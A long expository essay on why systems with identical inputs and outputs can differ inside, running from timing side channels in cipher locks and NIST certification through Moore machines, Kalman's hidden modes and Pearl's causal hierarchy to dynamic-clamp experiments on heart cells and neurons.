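A thief with an accurate timer tries 00000000 on the hasty lock, then 10000000, and so on. Each answer takes one microsecond until the thief reaches 70000000, which takes two, so the key must start with 7. The thief then tries 71000000, 72000000 and 73000000. The last answer takes three microseconds, so the second digit is 3. Each digit needs at most ten attempts, so the thief finds the whole key in at most 80. On the steady lock every answer takes eight microseconds, and the thief may have to try all 100 million codes.

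The locks give the same "yes" or "no" to every code, but they differ in how long they take to answer. They are therefore input-output equivalent only if the output doesn't include timing. Equivalence at the level of symbols does not guarantee that a key stays secret from someone who can time the answers.

Even if a cipher machine takes the same time with every key, a simulation of it may not. The simulation's timing depends on the computer it runs on, where fetching a number from memory takes longer if the processor has not used it recently. If the program looks up different entries for different keys, as an Enigma simulator does, those delays can depend on the key. So a program can reproduce a cipher exactly and still leak information about the key through its timing, even if the original machine did not.

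### Security that comes from physics

Side channels in a physical device undermine the security that its cipher has in theory. Other devices are secure only because of their physical properties.

A hardware random-number source measures an unpredictable process, such as the electrical noise in a resistor, and turns the readings into bits. Keys must be made from such bits because an attacker who can predict a key doesn't have to break the cipher. A program can imitate the source with a *pseudorandom generator*, which calculates a long sequence of bits from a starting number called the seed. If the generator is good, the sequence passes the same statistical tests as the noise. The simulation then succeeds by the standard that Simmons applied to the simulated coin, which is based only on how often each result comes up.

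However, anyone who knows the seed can calculate the entire sequence. If the program takes its seed from the clock in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day has only 86,400 seeds to try. The bits in a recording of a physical source are as random as they were the first time, but anyone with a copy of the file knows which ones come next. Most computers therefore take the seed from a physical source, which supplies the initial unpredictability that a program can't, and use a program to stretch it into as many bits as they need.

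*Quantum key distribution* lets two people agree on a secret key by sending single particles of light, or photons. In Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard's 1984 method, the sender encodes each random bit in a photon's polarisation, choosing at random between an upright and a diagonal encoding. The receiver also picks an encoding at random for each measurement. The receiver gets the right bit if the choices match, and a random one otherwise. Afterwards the two announce their encodings, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the encodings matched.

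An eavesdropper who measures a photon in transit also has to guess its encoding. Half the guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess disturbs the photon so that the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time. Measuring every photon therefore causes errors in a quarter of the bits that the sender and receiver keep. If they compare 40 of those bits, the chance of finding no error is (3/4)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000.

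Suppose that two laptops simulate all this over an ordinary cable. Each simulated photon is a pair of numbers, one for the encoding and one for the bit. The programmer can include a simulated eavesdropper who guesses encodings, and the simulation will correctly show errors in a quarter of the bits. But a real eavesdropper on the cable can copy both numbers without guessing and send them on unchanged, causing no errors. She couldn't do this with real photons, because the laws of physics prevent anyone from perfectly copying a photon in an unknown state. The programmer could encrypt the numbers, but then the security would come from the encryption, which would need a secret key of its own.

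Real photons are necessary for security but not sufficient. Researchers have blinded the detectors of commercial systems with bright light and learned the key without causing the expected errors. These detectors violated the security proof's assumption that they would respond only to the photon's state.

### What US certificates cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one programme to test whether a cryptographic product gives the right outputs and another to test whether it is secure as a device.

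NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* tests products only by their outputs. The maker states what the product can do, such as which message lengths it supports, and a server generates suitable test inputs. The product processes them, and the server checks the results. In the simplest form, the known-answer test, the examiner already has the correct output for each input. NIST describes the procedure as "entirely black-box" and never receives the product. Both of the locks above would pass such a test.

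Passing is necessary for a module certificate but not enough. A *module* is the hardware or software unit that carries out the cryptography, and independent laboratories test it against the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four security levels. According to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), hardware at levels 2 to 4 must resist or respond to physical tampering. These requirements may not apply to a program. One certificate in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), active until November 2031, covers a software library for the Go programming language at level 1. It lists the library's approved algorithms and marks physical security and non-invasive security, which concerns side-channel attacks, as "N/A".

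NIST has been slower to settle how to test for side channels. Schaffer (2021) published a draft of *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* for comment, and NIST was still working on it in January 2025. ISO (2024), however, has published an international standard with test methods for such attacks.

NIST has a separate standard for random sources, SP 800-90B, which requires statistical tests and an explanation from the maker of why the physical process is unpredictable. The explanation matters because a pseudorandom generator with a known seed could pass the tests.

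The module programme has just changed over from an older standard, FIPS 140-2. The last certificates under that standard moved to a historical list in September 2026, under the timetable in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. Agencies can keep modules with those certificates in existing systems, but 808bits advises against including them in new federal purchases. More than 1,000 modules have active certificates, but few cover the newer algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found two of the main ones in only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records. OpenSSL, a widely used software library, released both algorithms in April 2025 and got its certificate about 19 months later. In the meantime it could encipher correctly, but organisations that must use validated modules could not rely on it.

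Even a module certificate doesn't rule out leaks. 808bits lists several flaws that shipped in validated modules. One of them, EUCLEAK, let an attacker with physical access recover a signing key from a security chip's electromagnetic emissions, although the chip's signatures were correct.

### Turing's small program

Black-box tests can also try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. AES, the standard US cipher, works on blocks of 128 bits, so each key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A dishonest manufacturer could build a device that enciphers every block correctly except for one secret block, which makes it output its key. The tests would almost certainly miss that block.

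Ciphers are especially hard to judge from samples because their designers try to make the outputs uninformative. In 1950 Alan Turing, who had helped break Enigma at Bletchley Park, described a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies "to be able to predict any replies to untried values".

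Turing never explained how the program worked. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that it simulated a wheeled cipher machine, possibly a version of Tunny, which the German army used for its highest-level messages. Tunny's wheels generated five binary digits for each letter, and the machine added these to the letter's own five-digit code, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. If the letter was 01101 and the wheels produced 00100, the ciphertext was 01001. The settings of ten such wheels take up 403 bits, and the Manchester computer's 1,000 units of storage held 40,000 bits. The computer could carry out about 1,000 instructions in two seconds. The simulation would have fitted within these limits, but the surviving documents don't show whether Turing wrote it.

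Turing argued that failing to find the rules behind some behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Other writers have extended his example to argue that if analysing a small program can take a thousand years, analysing the brain must take longer. Copeland and Proudfoot reject this argument because cipher machines are designed to be difficult to analyse, and a more complicated system may be easier. Some cipher machines have been analysed despite their design. Purple treated six letters of the alphabet differently from the other twenty, and the Americans worked out enough from intercepted messages to build their copy. They could infer which substitutions the machine made, but they could not have inferred its mechanism even from a complete list of its outputs, since different mechanisms can produce the same list.

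## What mathematics says about equal outputs and different insides

The Americans who rebuilt Purple knew which letters it produced but not how. Electrical engineers and mathematicians have met the same limit in circuits, machines with memory and systems of equations. They can often say exactly which features of a system can be determined from its outputs.

### Three circuits behind the same terminals

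A sealed box contains a 12-volt source that drives current through a 4-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in series. Two terminals on the outside connect to the ends of the 2-ohm resistor. If someone attaches a device that draws a current I, the voltage V between the terminals falls. The current through the 4-ohm resistor has to supply both the 2-ohm resistor and the device, so

(12 − V)/4 = V/2 + I, which gives V = 4 − (4/3) I

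Any box that obeys this last equation behaves in the same way at its terminals, and there are two especially simple ones. The *Thévenin equivalent* is a 4-volt source in series with a resistor of 4/3 ohms. The *Norton equivalent* is a source that always supplies 3 amps, with a resistor of 4/3 ohms beside it in parallel. If someone attaches a 2-ohm resistor to any of the three boxes, it draws 1.2 amps and receives 2.88 watts. The heat inside the boxes is another matter:

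| Attached to the terminals | Heat in the original | Heat in the Thévenin box | Heat in the Norton box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 W | 0 W | 12 W |
| A 2-ohm resistor | 25.9 W | 1.9 W | 4.3 W |
| A wire with no resistance | 36 W | 12 W | 0 W |

If the components are ideal, no electrical test at the terminals can tell the boxes apart, but feeling the lids for warmth can. Input-output equivalence at the terminals guarantees that a box can run a given lamp, but it doesn't determine how warm the box gets or how soon its battery runs down. Adding a fixed amount of heat can't correct for the difference, because the Norton box is the warmer of the two simple boxes when nothing is attached and the cooler one when a wire joins the terminals.

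Hermann von Helmholtz published the voltage-source version of this result in 1853, thirty years before Léon Charles Thévenin, while studying the electricity of animal tissue. Physiologists were attaching a galvanometer to two points on a muscle, and Helmholtz wanted to relate the currents they measured to the sources inside. He found that any arrangement of steady sources in the tissue has the same effect on an outside circuit as one source and one resistance, so physiologists could learn only two numbers from those two points, the source's voltage and the resistance.

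### What Moore's experimenter can find out

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* deals with boxes that, unlike resistors, have memory. A Moore machine has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and the state and the input together determine the next state. An experimenter can feed in any sequence of inputs and watch the outputs, but can't open the box.

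Suppose a box has a button and a lamp. Inside is a wheel with four positions, A to D, which advances one position at each press and returns from D to A. The lamp shines in positions B and D. To find out how many positions an experimenter can distinguish from outside the box, we first sort them by output into a dark group (A and C) and a bright group (B and D). Then we check whether a press ever takes two members of one group into different groups. It doesn't, since A and C both lead to bright positions and B and D both lead to dark ones. No sequence of presses will ever distinguish A from C or B from D, so an ordinary on-off switch, which has only two states, could produce the same outputs as the wheel.

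If the lamp shines only in D, the dark group starts out as A, B and C. A press takes C to D but takes A and B to dark positions, so C splits off. A press takes A to B and B to C, and since B and C are now in different groups, A and B separate as well. The experimenter can therefore tell all four positions apart.

Continuing until no group splits gives the *minimal machine*. Moore proved that, among all the machines that no single experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from differences in the names of the states. The theorem applies to machines whose inputs can take them from any state to any other.

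The outputs determine the minimal machine. The thermostat's has four states, because the relay's position shows up in the output now and the strip's position shows up a minute later. The electronic logger and both chips have the same minimal machine. A minimal machine consists only of states and the transitions between them. It doesn't specify which component stores what, so it doesn't distinguish the two chips, even though they respond differently when someone holds a bit fixed.

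This assumes that the experimenter can keep testing forever. Moore also showed that, for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results and yet behaves differently. A thermostat could work perfectly for a million minutes and then switch itself off, much like the cipher device with one secret block that reveals its key. A finite test is enough if the number of states is limited. If two machines with at most n states each behave differently, some sequence of no more than 2n − 1 inputs will expose the difference. For four-state thermostats that read only cold or warm, that means trying 128 sequences of seven readings. A tester who knew that a rival thermostat had no more than four states, and who could reset it before each trial, could find out in an afternoon or two whether it behaved differently. But the limit on states is a fact about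 the inside of the device, and the tester has to learn it from something other than the outputs.

### Hidden modes

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved a matching result for linear systems, in which the state changes continuously and each rate of change is a weighted sum of states and inputs. Engineers often described such a system by its *transfer function*, a formula that relates the output to the input when the system starts from rest. Kalman objected to the habit of treating the formula and the system as the same thing. A small example shows why:

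x₁′ = −x₁ + u

x₂′ = 2x₂

y = x₁

Here u is the input, y is the output, and a prime marks a rate of change per second. The variable x₁ responds to the input and decays when the input stops. The variable x₂ grows at twice its own size per second, and neither the input nor x₁ affects it. If x₂ is exactly zero, it stays at zero. If a disturbance moves it to 0.001, it reaches 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, after five seconds and nearly half a million after ten. The output y is the same in all these cases. The system's transfer function is 1/(s + 1), the same as for x₁ on its own.

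Control engineers call x₂ a *hidden mode*. It is not *controllable*, because the input can't affect it, and not *observable*, because it doesn't affect the output. Lacking either property is enough to make it hidden. Lall's *Kalman canonical form* gives an example in which the input does affect x₂, with x₂′ = 2x₂ + u. Any use of the input now starts x₂ growing, but x₂ still has no effect on y.

Kalman's first example is a circuit that someone could build. A coil and a capacitor, each in series with a 1-ohm resistor, are connected in parallel between two terminals. If the coil's inductance in henries equals the capacitor's capacitance in farads, and the circuit starts from rest, then the current at the terminals in amps always equals the voltage in volts, just as it would for a single 1-ohm resistor. But a burst of voltage leaves energy in the coil and the capacitor. After the voltage returns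 to zero, current keeps circulating between them and warming the resistors, while an ammeter at the terminals reads zero.

Kalman showed that a linear system divides into as many as four parts, depending on whether the input can affect a part (controllability) and whether the part can affect the output (observability). Only the part that is both controllable and observable contributes to the transfer function. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, works through a system with one part of each kind whose transfer function is again just 1/(s + 1). Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed neglect of the other parts for many inaccurate stability analyses.

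A model is *minimal* if no model with fewer variables has the same transfer function. For linear systems with constant coefficients, a model is minimal exactly when it is completely controllable and observable. Any two minimal models of the same behaviour in these systems differ only by a fixed change of coordinates, which replaces the variables with combinations from which we can recover the originals, such as their sum and difference. Kalman quoted Moore's theorem and remarked that the two results concern "the same abstract facts" in different mathematical frameworks.

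The freedom to change coordinates matters because it allows large differences in scale. Multiplying every variable by three billion is a change of coordinates, and that was the difference between the research assembly and the power station. If the coefficients vary over time, the coordinates may have to vary too. Kalman pointed out that one model of the observed responses can then be stable while another is unstable, so an engineer may be unable to tell from those responses whether the system itself is stable.

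A simulation can also have hidden modes when its target has none. Engineers in the 1960s often solved equations on analogue computers, which represented each variable by a voltage and used a circuit called an integrator to accumulate its changes. A computer wired with more integrators than the minimal model needs has extra variables. In one of Kalman's examples, an extra variable is unstable but doesn't affect the output. Electrical noise makes it grow, and the simulation remains correct until the voltage exceeds the components' working range and the computer stops functioning. The failure comes from an intrinsic causal property of the computer that has no counterpart in the equations it was meant to solve.

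### Setting a variable by hand

Moore's and Kalman's experimenters can choose the inputs. Someone who only collects statistics has less information than they do, and someone who can set the internal parts has more. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers along similar lines. The *observational* layer covers what we see when we leave a system alone, and the *interventional* layer covers what would happen if we set some variable by hand. The *counterfactual* layer covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

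We can use a *structural causal model* to answer questions in all three layers. It has a rule for working out each variable from the others and from chance factors outside the model. To represent an intervention, we replace one variable's rule with a fixed value and leave the other rules unchanged.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes two models with the same statistics but different responses to an intervention. In both, X is 1 if a patient receives a treatment, Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and chance comes from two fair coins that show 0 or 1. In the *separate* model, X copies coin 1 and Y copies coin 2. In the *linked* model, X is 1 when the coins match. Y copies coin 1, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, coin 1 shows 0 and coin 2 shows 1.

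| Coins 1 and 2 | X and Y, separate model | X and Y, linked model | Y in the linked model if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time, so no one can distinguish the models from patient records, however many there are. But if a doctor treats everyone, half of the patients recover in the separate model and three quarters in the linked one. The difference comes entirely from the exception in the rule for Y. This exception never applies when the system is left alone, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ.

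Statistics can also make a drug that is harmful on average look beneficial. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74 per cent of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. But 25 per cent would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40 per cent if they gave it to nobody. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Resistant patients usually have a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe it, so the people who take the drug are mostly the ones who benefit.

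Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their *causal hierarchy theorem* that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts in one layer leave some facts in the layer above undetermined. "Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The gap between observation and intervention exists for every model, since there is always another model with the same observational statistics but different responses to intervention.

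*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that counterfactual facts determine interventional ones, and that observation is the case of an empty intervention. But observational facts can leave out much of the information needed to answer interventional questions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed number of bits is enough to answer every observational question, however many variables there are, while the number needed for interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables.

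Despite the theorem, researchers learn about causes from statistics all the time, but they have to add an assumption about the system, for example about which variables can influence which. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the saying "no causes-in, no causes-out" from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

Input-output equivalence falls between Pearl's first two layers. A tester who chooses the inputs is intervening, but only at the interface, so the tester can learn how the inputs affect the outputs and may still know nothing about how the internal parts affect each other. This problem doesn't depend on chance. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats models with identical histories but different responses to intervention as a finite, deterministic case of it.

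### Two registers and their imitators

Kanai and Ma analyse such a case. Their system has two binary variables, x and y, and a binary input u. With a prime now marking the value at the next step, the rules are

x′ = y, y′ = x XOR u

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is x.

Suppose x and y both start at 0, and u is 1 for the first two steps and 0 after that. The pair (x, y) goes from 00 to 01 to 11 and stays there, so the output is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Each variable now keeps the other at 1, even though the input u is now 0.

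The obvious way to build this uses two registers, x and y, that are overwritten at every step. If an experimenter clamps y at 0 from step 3 on, the output drops to 0 at step 4 and stays there. If the experimenter sets y to 0 only at step 3, the output alternates between 0 and 1, because the remaining 1 moves back and forth between the registers.

A second design follows from Kalman's changes of coordinates. It keeps x but replaces y with z, which is 1 when x and y differ. The rules become

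x′ = x XOR z, z′ = z XOR u

This recoded version has four states that match the original four one to one, and it always gives the same outputs. But while x and y affect each other in the original, here x has no effect on the other register, z, which only tracks whether the number of 1s in the input has been odd or even. Structural equivalence therefore doesn't even guarantee that two parts influence each other when their counterparts do.

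The unfolded version is the loop-free circuit described earlier, with separate components for every step. A run of 100 steps takes 202 components, each of which computes its value once and keeps it. Setting the y component for step 3 to 0 makes the output alternate, just as a momentary change does in the registers. But clamping y means holding a whole row of components rather than setting a single one. At step 50, one can still read the value of y at step 3 from the unfolded circuit, but not from the registers.

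A lookup table stores the right output for every input history. For histories of up to 100 steps, it needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. Altering an entry changes the output for that history only. No entry corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma also consider a recording of one run, which fails as soon as the input differs from the original.

| Version | Input-output equivalent? | Structurally equivalent? | Interventionally equivalent? |
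|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recoded registers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes, up to its last step | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes, for the histories it stores | No | No |
| Recording | No | No | No |

Kanai and Ma formalize the strictest of these comparisons as *mechanism-enriched* equivalence. In Moore's theory, two states count as the same if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. Under the mechanism-enriched definition, they must also lead to the same readings of every internal part, or combination of parts, after every admissible intervention. Two systems match only if their states, inputs, interventions and readings pair off one to one. This is a more detailed version of interventional equivalence. Kanai and Ma use it in an argument about simulated minds, and unfolding comes from a dispute over theories of consciousness, but the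 definitions apply equally to simple systems such as thermostats.

A good deal depends on which interventions count as "admissible". A critic could let one intervention on the registers correspond to a coordinated set of interventions on the unfolded circuit. Clamping y would then have a counterpart, and the two systems would respond alike over the first 100 steps. Kanai and Ma rule this out by requiring that interventions belong to the system's own physical organisation, and a row of separate components does not count as a part by that standard. The requirement is reasonable for two registers on a circuit board but harder to apply to a brain or a large computer, whose parts aren't obvious. Kanai and Ma leave open which level of detail is right. They also note that nobody has yet extended the uniqueness theorem for minimal machines to the mechanism-enriched case, and that their definitions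 cover only deterministic, finite-state systems that change in discrete steps.

### When outputs identify the inside

Quantum physics appears to be an exception. In *self-testing*, a term that Dominic Mayers and Andrew Yao introduced, physicists work out the quantum state inside sealed devices from their outputs alone.

One such test is a game for two boxes. A referee sends each box a random bit, and each box replies with a bit. The boxes win if their replies match, unless both were sent a 1, when their replies must differ. Boxes that run ordinary programs can win at most 75 per cent of the time, even if they share a long list of random numbers. They can reach 75 per cent by always answering 0. Boxes that contain *entangled* particles, whose joint state cannot be fully described by describing each particle separately, can do better. In 1980 Boris Tsirelson proved that their limit is cos²(π/8),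 or about 85.4 per cent.

A pair of boxes that reaches this limit must contain a maximally entangled pair of qubits, the simplest quantum systems, and must measure them in essentially one way. Boxes that come close to the limit must contain something close to that state. The outputs do not determine which coordinates each box uses, or whether it contains further equipment that plays no part in the game. Kalman found much the same freedoms in linear systems, where neither the coordinates nor the hidden modes can be worked out from the outputs. Still, the outputs determine far more about these boxes than about the sealed circuits, where any number of arrangements could produce the same voltages.

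But the result holds only if the boxes can't communicate once they have their questions. Suppose they contain ordinary laptops that share a cable and a list of random bits. The first laptop sends its question down the cable and replies with the next bit on the list. The other laptop gives the same reply, or the opposite one if both questions were 1. This strategy wins every round. If the laptops are programmed to lose 14.6 per cent of rounds, chosen at random, their statistics exactly match those of the entangled boxes. Each laptop's replies look like coin tosses when taken alone, so the cable can't be detected from the record.

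"The boxes cannot communicate" is a causal assumption. It means that changing one box's question would send no signal that could alter the other's reply. Physicists support it with facts about the set-up, not the replies. In a 2015 experiment in Delft, the devices were 1.3 kilometres apart. Light takes more than four microseconds to cover that distance, so no signal about one device's question could reach the other device if it replied sooner than that. Self-testing also assumes that the boxes could not predict the referee's questions and that quantum theory is correct. It therefore fits Cartwright's saying, because it needs a causal assumption to reach a causal conclusion.

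### When the match is only approximate

Real devices are noisy and programs round their numbers, so exact equivalence is rare outside mathematics. Kanai and Ma have a theorem for approximate cases. If a property changes by at most L times as much as the system's causal organisation does, for some fixed number L, then a copy whose organisation is within ε of the original's will differ from it in that property by at most Lε. The proof takes one line, but it is hard to know whether such an L exists and how big it is.

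L can be enormous even for a simple system such as the *doubling map*, which starts with a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step, and subtracts 1 whenever the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, and then repeats those four values forever. The map is chaotic because any small error doubles at every step. For predicting x after 50 steps, L is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

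Most computers store numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of binary digits, typically 53. They can't store 0.1 exactly, because in binary its digits never end, and the nearest available number is too large by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. For a long time the error is invisible. Then it takes over:

| Step | True value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.40625 |
| 52 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
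| 53 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 0 |

After step 55 the computed value stays at 0. Any starting number that the computer can store eventually reaches 0 too. Doubling a number in binary moves all its digits one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes the digit that has crossed the binary point. Once all the stored digits have been removed, only zeros are left.

The computer made no error during the run, because doubling and subtracting 1 are exact in floating-point arithmetic. The program followed the true path of the number it had stored, but that number is untypical. From almost every starting point on the real line, the doubling map visits all parts of the interval equally often, and the long-run average of x is 0.5. The stored number has finitely many binary digits, and every such number ends at 0. Two starting points can be arbitrarily close and still have averages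 of 0.5 and 0, so no L exists for this property.

Storing 1,000 digits only postpones the collapse to about step 1,000. Other remedies work, but the right one depends on the simulation's purpose. A program that stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 will repeat the correct four values indefinitely. A program that fills the last binary place with a new random digit at each step will produce a path that spreads evenly over the interval and has the right average, but soon departs from the starting number's true path. The right averages are enough for studying climate, but forecasting tomorrow's weather requires the right path.

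In many chaotic systems, rounding errors keep the computed path from collapsing, and mathematicians have asked what such a path represents. In 1987, Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi proved that a computed path of the logistic map, which replaces x with a multiple of x(1 − x), stayed within 10⁻⁸ of a true path for ten million steps. The true path started from a slightly different point. This property, called *shadowing*, is reassuring if any realistic path will do. But it does not guarantee correct averages, because the computed path of the doubling map coincides with a true path and still has the wrong average.

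In 2019, Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang generalised the doubling map by multiplying by a number β instead of 2. They then compared averages from floating-point runs with exact values known from theory. For even whole numbers, including 2, the long-run behaviour was completely wrong. For odd whole numbers it was much better, though the errors were still about a hundred times larger than rounding would explain. When β was not a whole number, the runs looked normal, but some averages were off by as much as 14 per cent. They concluded that higher floating-point precision would not fix this.

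## Laboratory experiments with simulated neurons and quantum processors

Theorems can show which properties may differ between two systems whose inputs and outputs match. Experimenters can test whether a particular simulation produces a particular effect by connecting it to living tissue or building it from suitable matter, and measuring what happens. Neuroscientists have been connecting computer models to nerve cells since the early 1990s. More recently, physicists have built simulations out of entangled particles, and they disagree about whether some of these are still simulations.

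### A simulated channel in a living cell

A nerve cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, typically several tens of millivolts, with the inside negative. Ion channels are proteins in the membrane that change this voltage by letting charged atoms such as sodium, potassium and calcium through. The current through one kind of channel is roughly

I = g(V − E)

where V is the cell's voltage and g is the conductance of the channels, a measure of how easily current passes through them. E is the *reversal potential*, the voltage at which the current stops and changes direction. Electrically, the open channels are a Thévenin box with a source of voltage E and a resistance of 1/g.

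Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues (1993) used this relation to add simulated channels to real neurons, a method they called the *dynamic clamp*. A computer reads V through an electrode, calculates the current that the simulated channels would pass, and injects that current into the cell. It repeats this cycle with each new voltage, thousands of times a second on later systems.

*The dynamic clamp comes of age* (Prinz, Abbott and Marder, 2004) compares the effects of real and simulated GABA on a neuron from a crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach. GABA is a chemical messenger that opens channels in this neuron. Real GABA and the simulated channels both lowered the cell's voltage and reduced its response to small pulses of test current.

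The weaker response shows that the computer did more than inject a fixed current into the cell. Suppose a neuron has a conductance of 20 nanosiemens and rests at −46 millivolts. A pulse of −0.5 nanoamps then lowers its voltage by 25 millivolts. If we add another 20 nanosiemens with a reversal potential of −75 millivolts, the resting voltage falls to −60.5 millivolts, halfway between the two. The same pulse now lowers the voltage by only 12.5 millivolts, because the total conductance has doubled. A steady injected current could produce the same resting voltage, but the pulse would still lower it by 25 millivolts.

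The dynamic clamp can also cancel the effect of existing channels. A sharp electrode makes a hole in the cell it enters, and current leaks through the hole. In neurons that control a leech's heartbeat, this leak suppresses their natural bursts of firing. Researchers restored the bursts by simulating a negative leak that cancelled the real one.

### The calcium that does not arrive

When a heart muscle cell beats, its voltage jumps and stays high for a while before falling. This plateau depends on calcium channels. In *Dynamic clamping human and rabbit atrial calcium current*, Kettlewell, Saxena and colleagues (2019) took heart cells from rabbits and patients having heart surgery. They blocked the calcium channels with the drug nifedipine and had a computer supply the missing current, updating it every 50 microseconds.

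In the rabbit cells, the channels had a maximum conductance of 15 nanosiemens and a reversal potential of +49.5 millivolts. Suppose that at some moment a fifth of the channels are open, so that g is 3 nanosiemens, and that V is −10 millivolts. Then

I = 3 × (−10 − 49.5) = −178.5 picoamps

The minus sign means that positive charge would flow into the cell, so the amplifier injects 178.5 picoamps of positive current for the next 50 microseconds. These cells have a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. If no other current flowed, the voltage would rise by

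(178.5 picoamps × 50 microseconds) / 50 picofarads ≈ 0.18 millivolts

At the next step the computer reads −9.82 millivolts and, if g has not changed, calculates a slightly smaller current of 178.0 picoamps.

If calcium carried all of that current, about 28,000 calcium ions would enter the cell through real channels in those 50 microseconds. None enter through the electrode, because other ions, such as potassium and chloride, carry its current. This difference affects the cell because calcium also signals it to contract.

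Kettlewell and colleagues measured both effects in rabbit cells, using a fluorescent dye to track the calcium:

| Condition | Voltage plateau | Calcium signal |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated cell | Normal | Normal |
| Channels blocked by the drug | Much shorter | Much smaller |
| Channels blocked, simulated current added | Restored | Still much smaller |
| Channels working, simulated current subtracted | Shorter, with a late tail | Unchanged |

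The last two rows separate the channel's electrical effect from its chemical effect. When the drug and the simulated current are combined, the cell has the voltage of a normal beat without the normal calcium signal. When the computer instead cancels the current of working channels, the calcium signal is normal but the voltage isn't. The separation was not quite complete, because the drug blocked only about two thirds of the calcium current in rabbit cells.

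A simulated current can still affect a cell's chemistry if the cell has parts that respond to voltage. *Applications of Dynamic Clamp to Cardiac Arrhythmia Research* describes an experiment on cells from dogs' hearts. Cells from the inner wall have a smaller potassium current than cells from the outer wall. When researchers replaced the inner cells' current with a larger simulated one, those cells contracted less strongly. The simulated current had changed the voltage, and the cells' own calcium channels responded by letting in less calcium.

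Kettlewell and colleagues then changed the simulated calcium channel in ways that no available drug could. Real channels open and close over certain ranges of voltage, and where the ranges overlap, a channel can reopen before the beat is over. This can cause extra voltage swings, which may contribute to an irregular heartbeat. Making the simulated channels open at voltages 15 millivolts lower caused such swings in 9 of 17 human cells. Extending the range over which they stayed open by 15 millivolts caused none in 18 cells. In 11 rabbit cells that had the swings for other reasons, narrowing the overlap by 10 millivolts always stopped them. Kettlewell and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a drug that narrows the overlap. Such a drug would also alter how much calcium enters the cell, an effect these experiments don't cover.

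Another limit is that the simulated channels act only where the electrode is, usually in the cell body, so the method can only approximate channels far out on a neuron's branches. *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, a study of brain cells, points out that the dynamic clamp mirrors the effects of additional channels without putting any in the membrane, though it calls them "extra" channels for simplicity.

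### Electronic neurons in a lobster's stomach

A lobster's stomatogastric ganglion contains a circuit of 14 neurons that fire in a repeating order and move food out of the stomach. Two types of these neurons, LP and PD, inhibit each other, so they fire in turn. Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues (1993), in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, connected a computer model of the LP neuron to a living PD neuron and updated the model every 0.7 milliseconds. They tuned the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the living LP neuron, which they had left in place. Then they increased one of the model's conductances. The model fired more often in each burst, which inhibited the PD neuron for longer and lengthened the cycle.

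In 1999 a team at the University of California, San Diego replaced living neurons with an electronic one. According to UCSD (1999), removing crucial neurons from the circuit disturbed its rhythm, and connecting an electronic neuron made from $7.50 worth of parts returned the rhythm to normal.

This electronic neuron was much simpler than the LP model. Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, describe the design, along with an improved version whose voltage x changes according to

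dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − 0.99z + I

Here I is the input current, y is a fast internal current and z is a slow one. A fourth variable changes even more slowly, like calcium moving between stores inside a cell. The formula has no terms for sodium or potassium channels. An experimenter who blocks a living neuron's potassium channels cannot do the same to the electronic neuron, so the two are not interventionally equivalent at the level of channels. The LP model has a separate conductance for each type of channel, but only further tests could show that changing one has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the living neuron.

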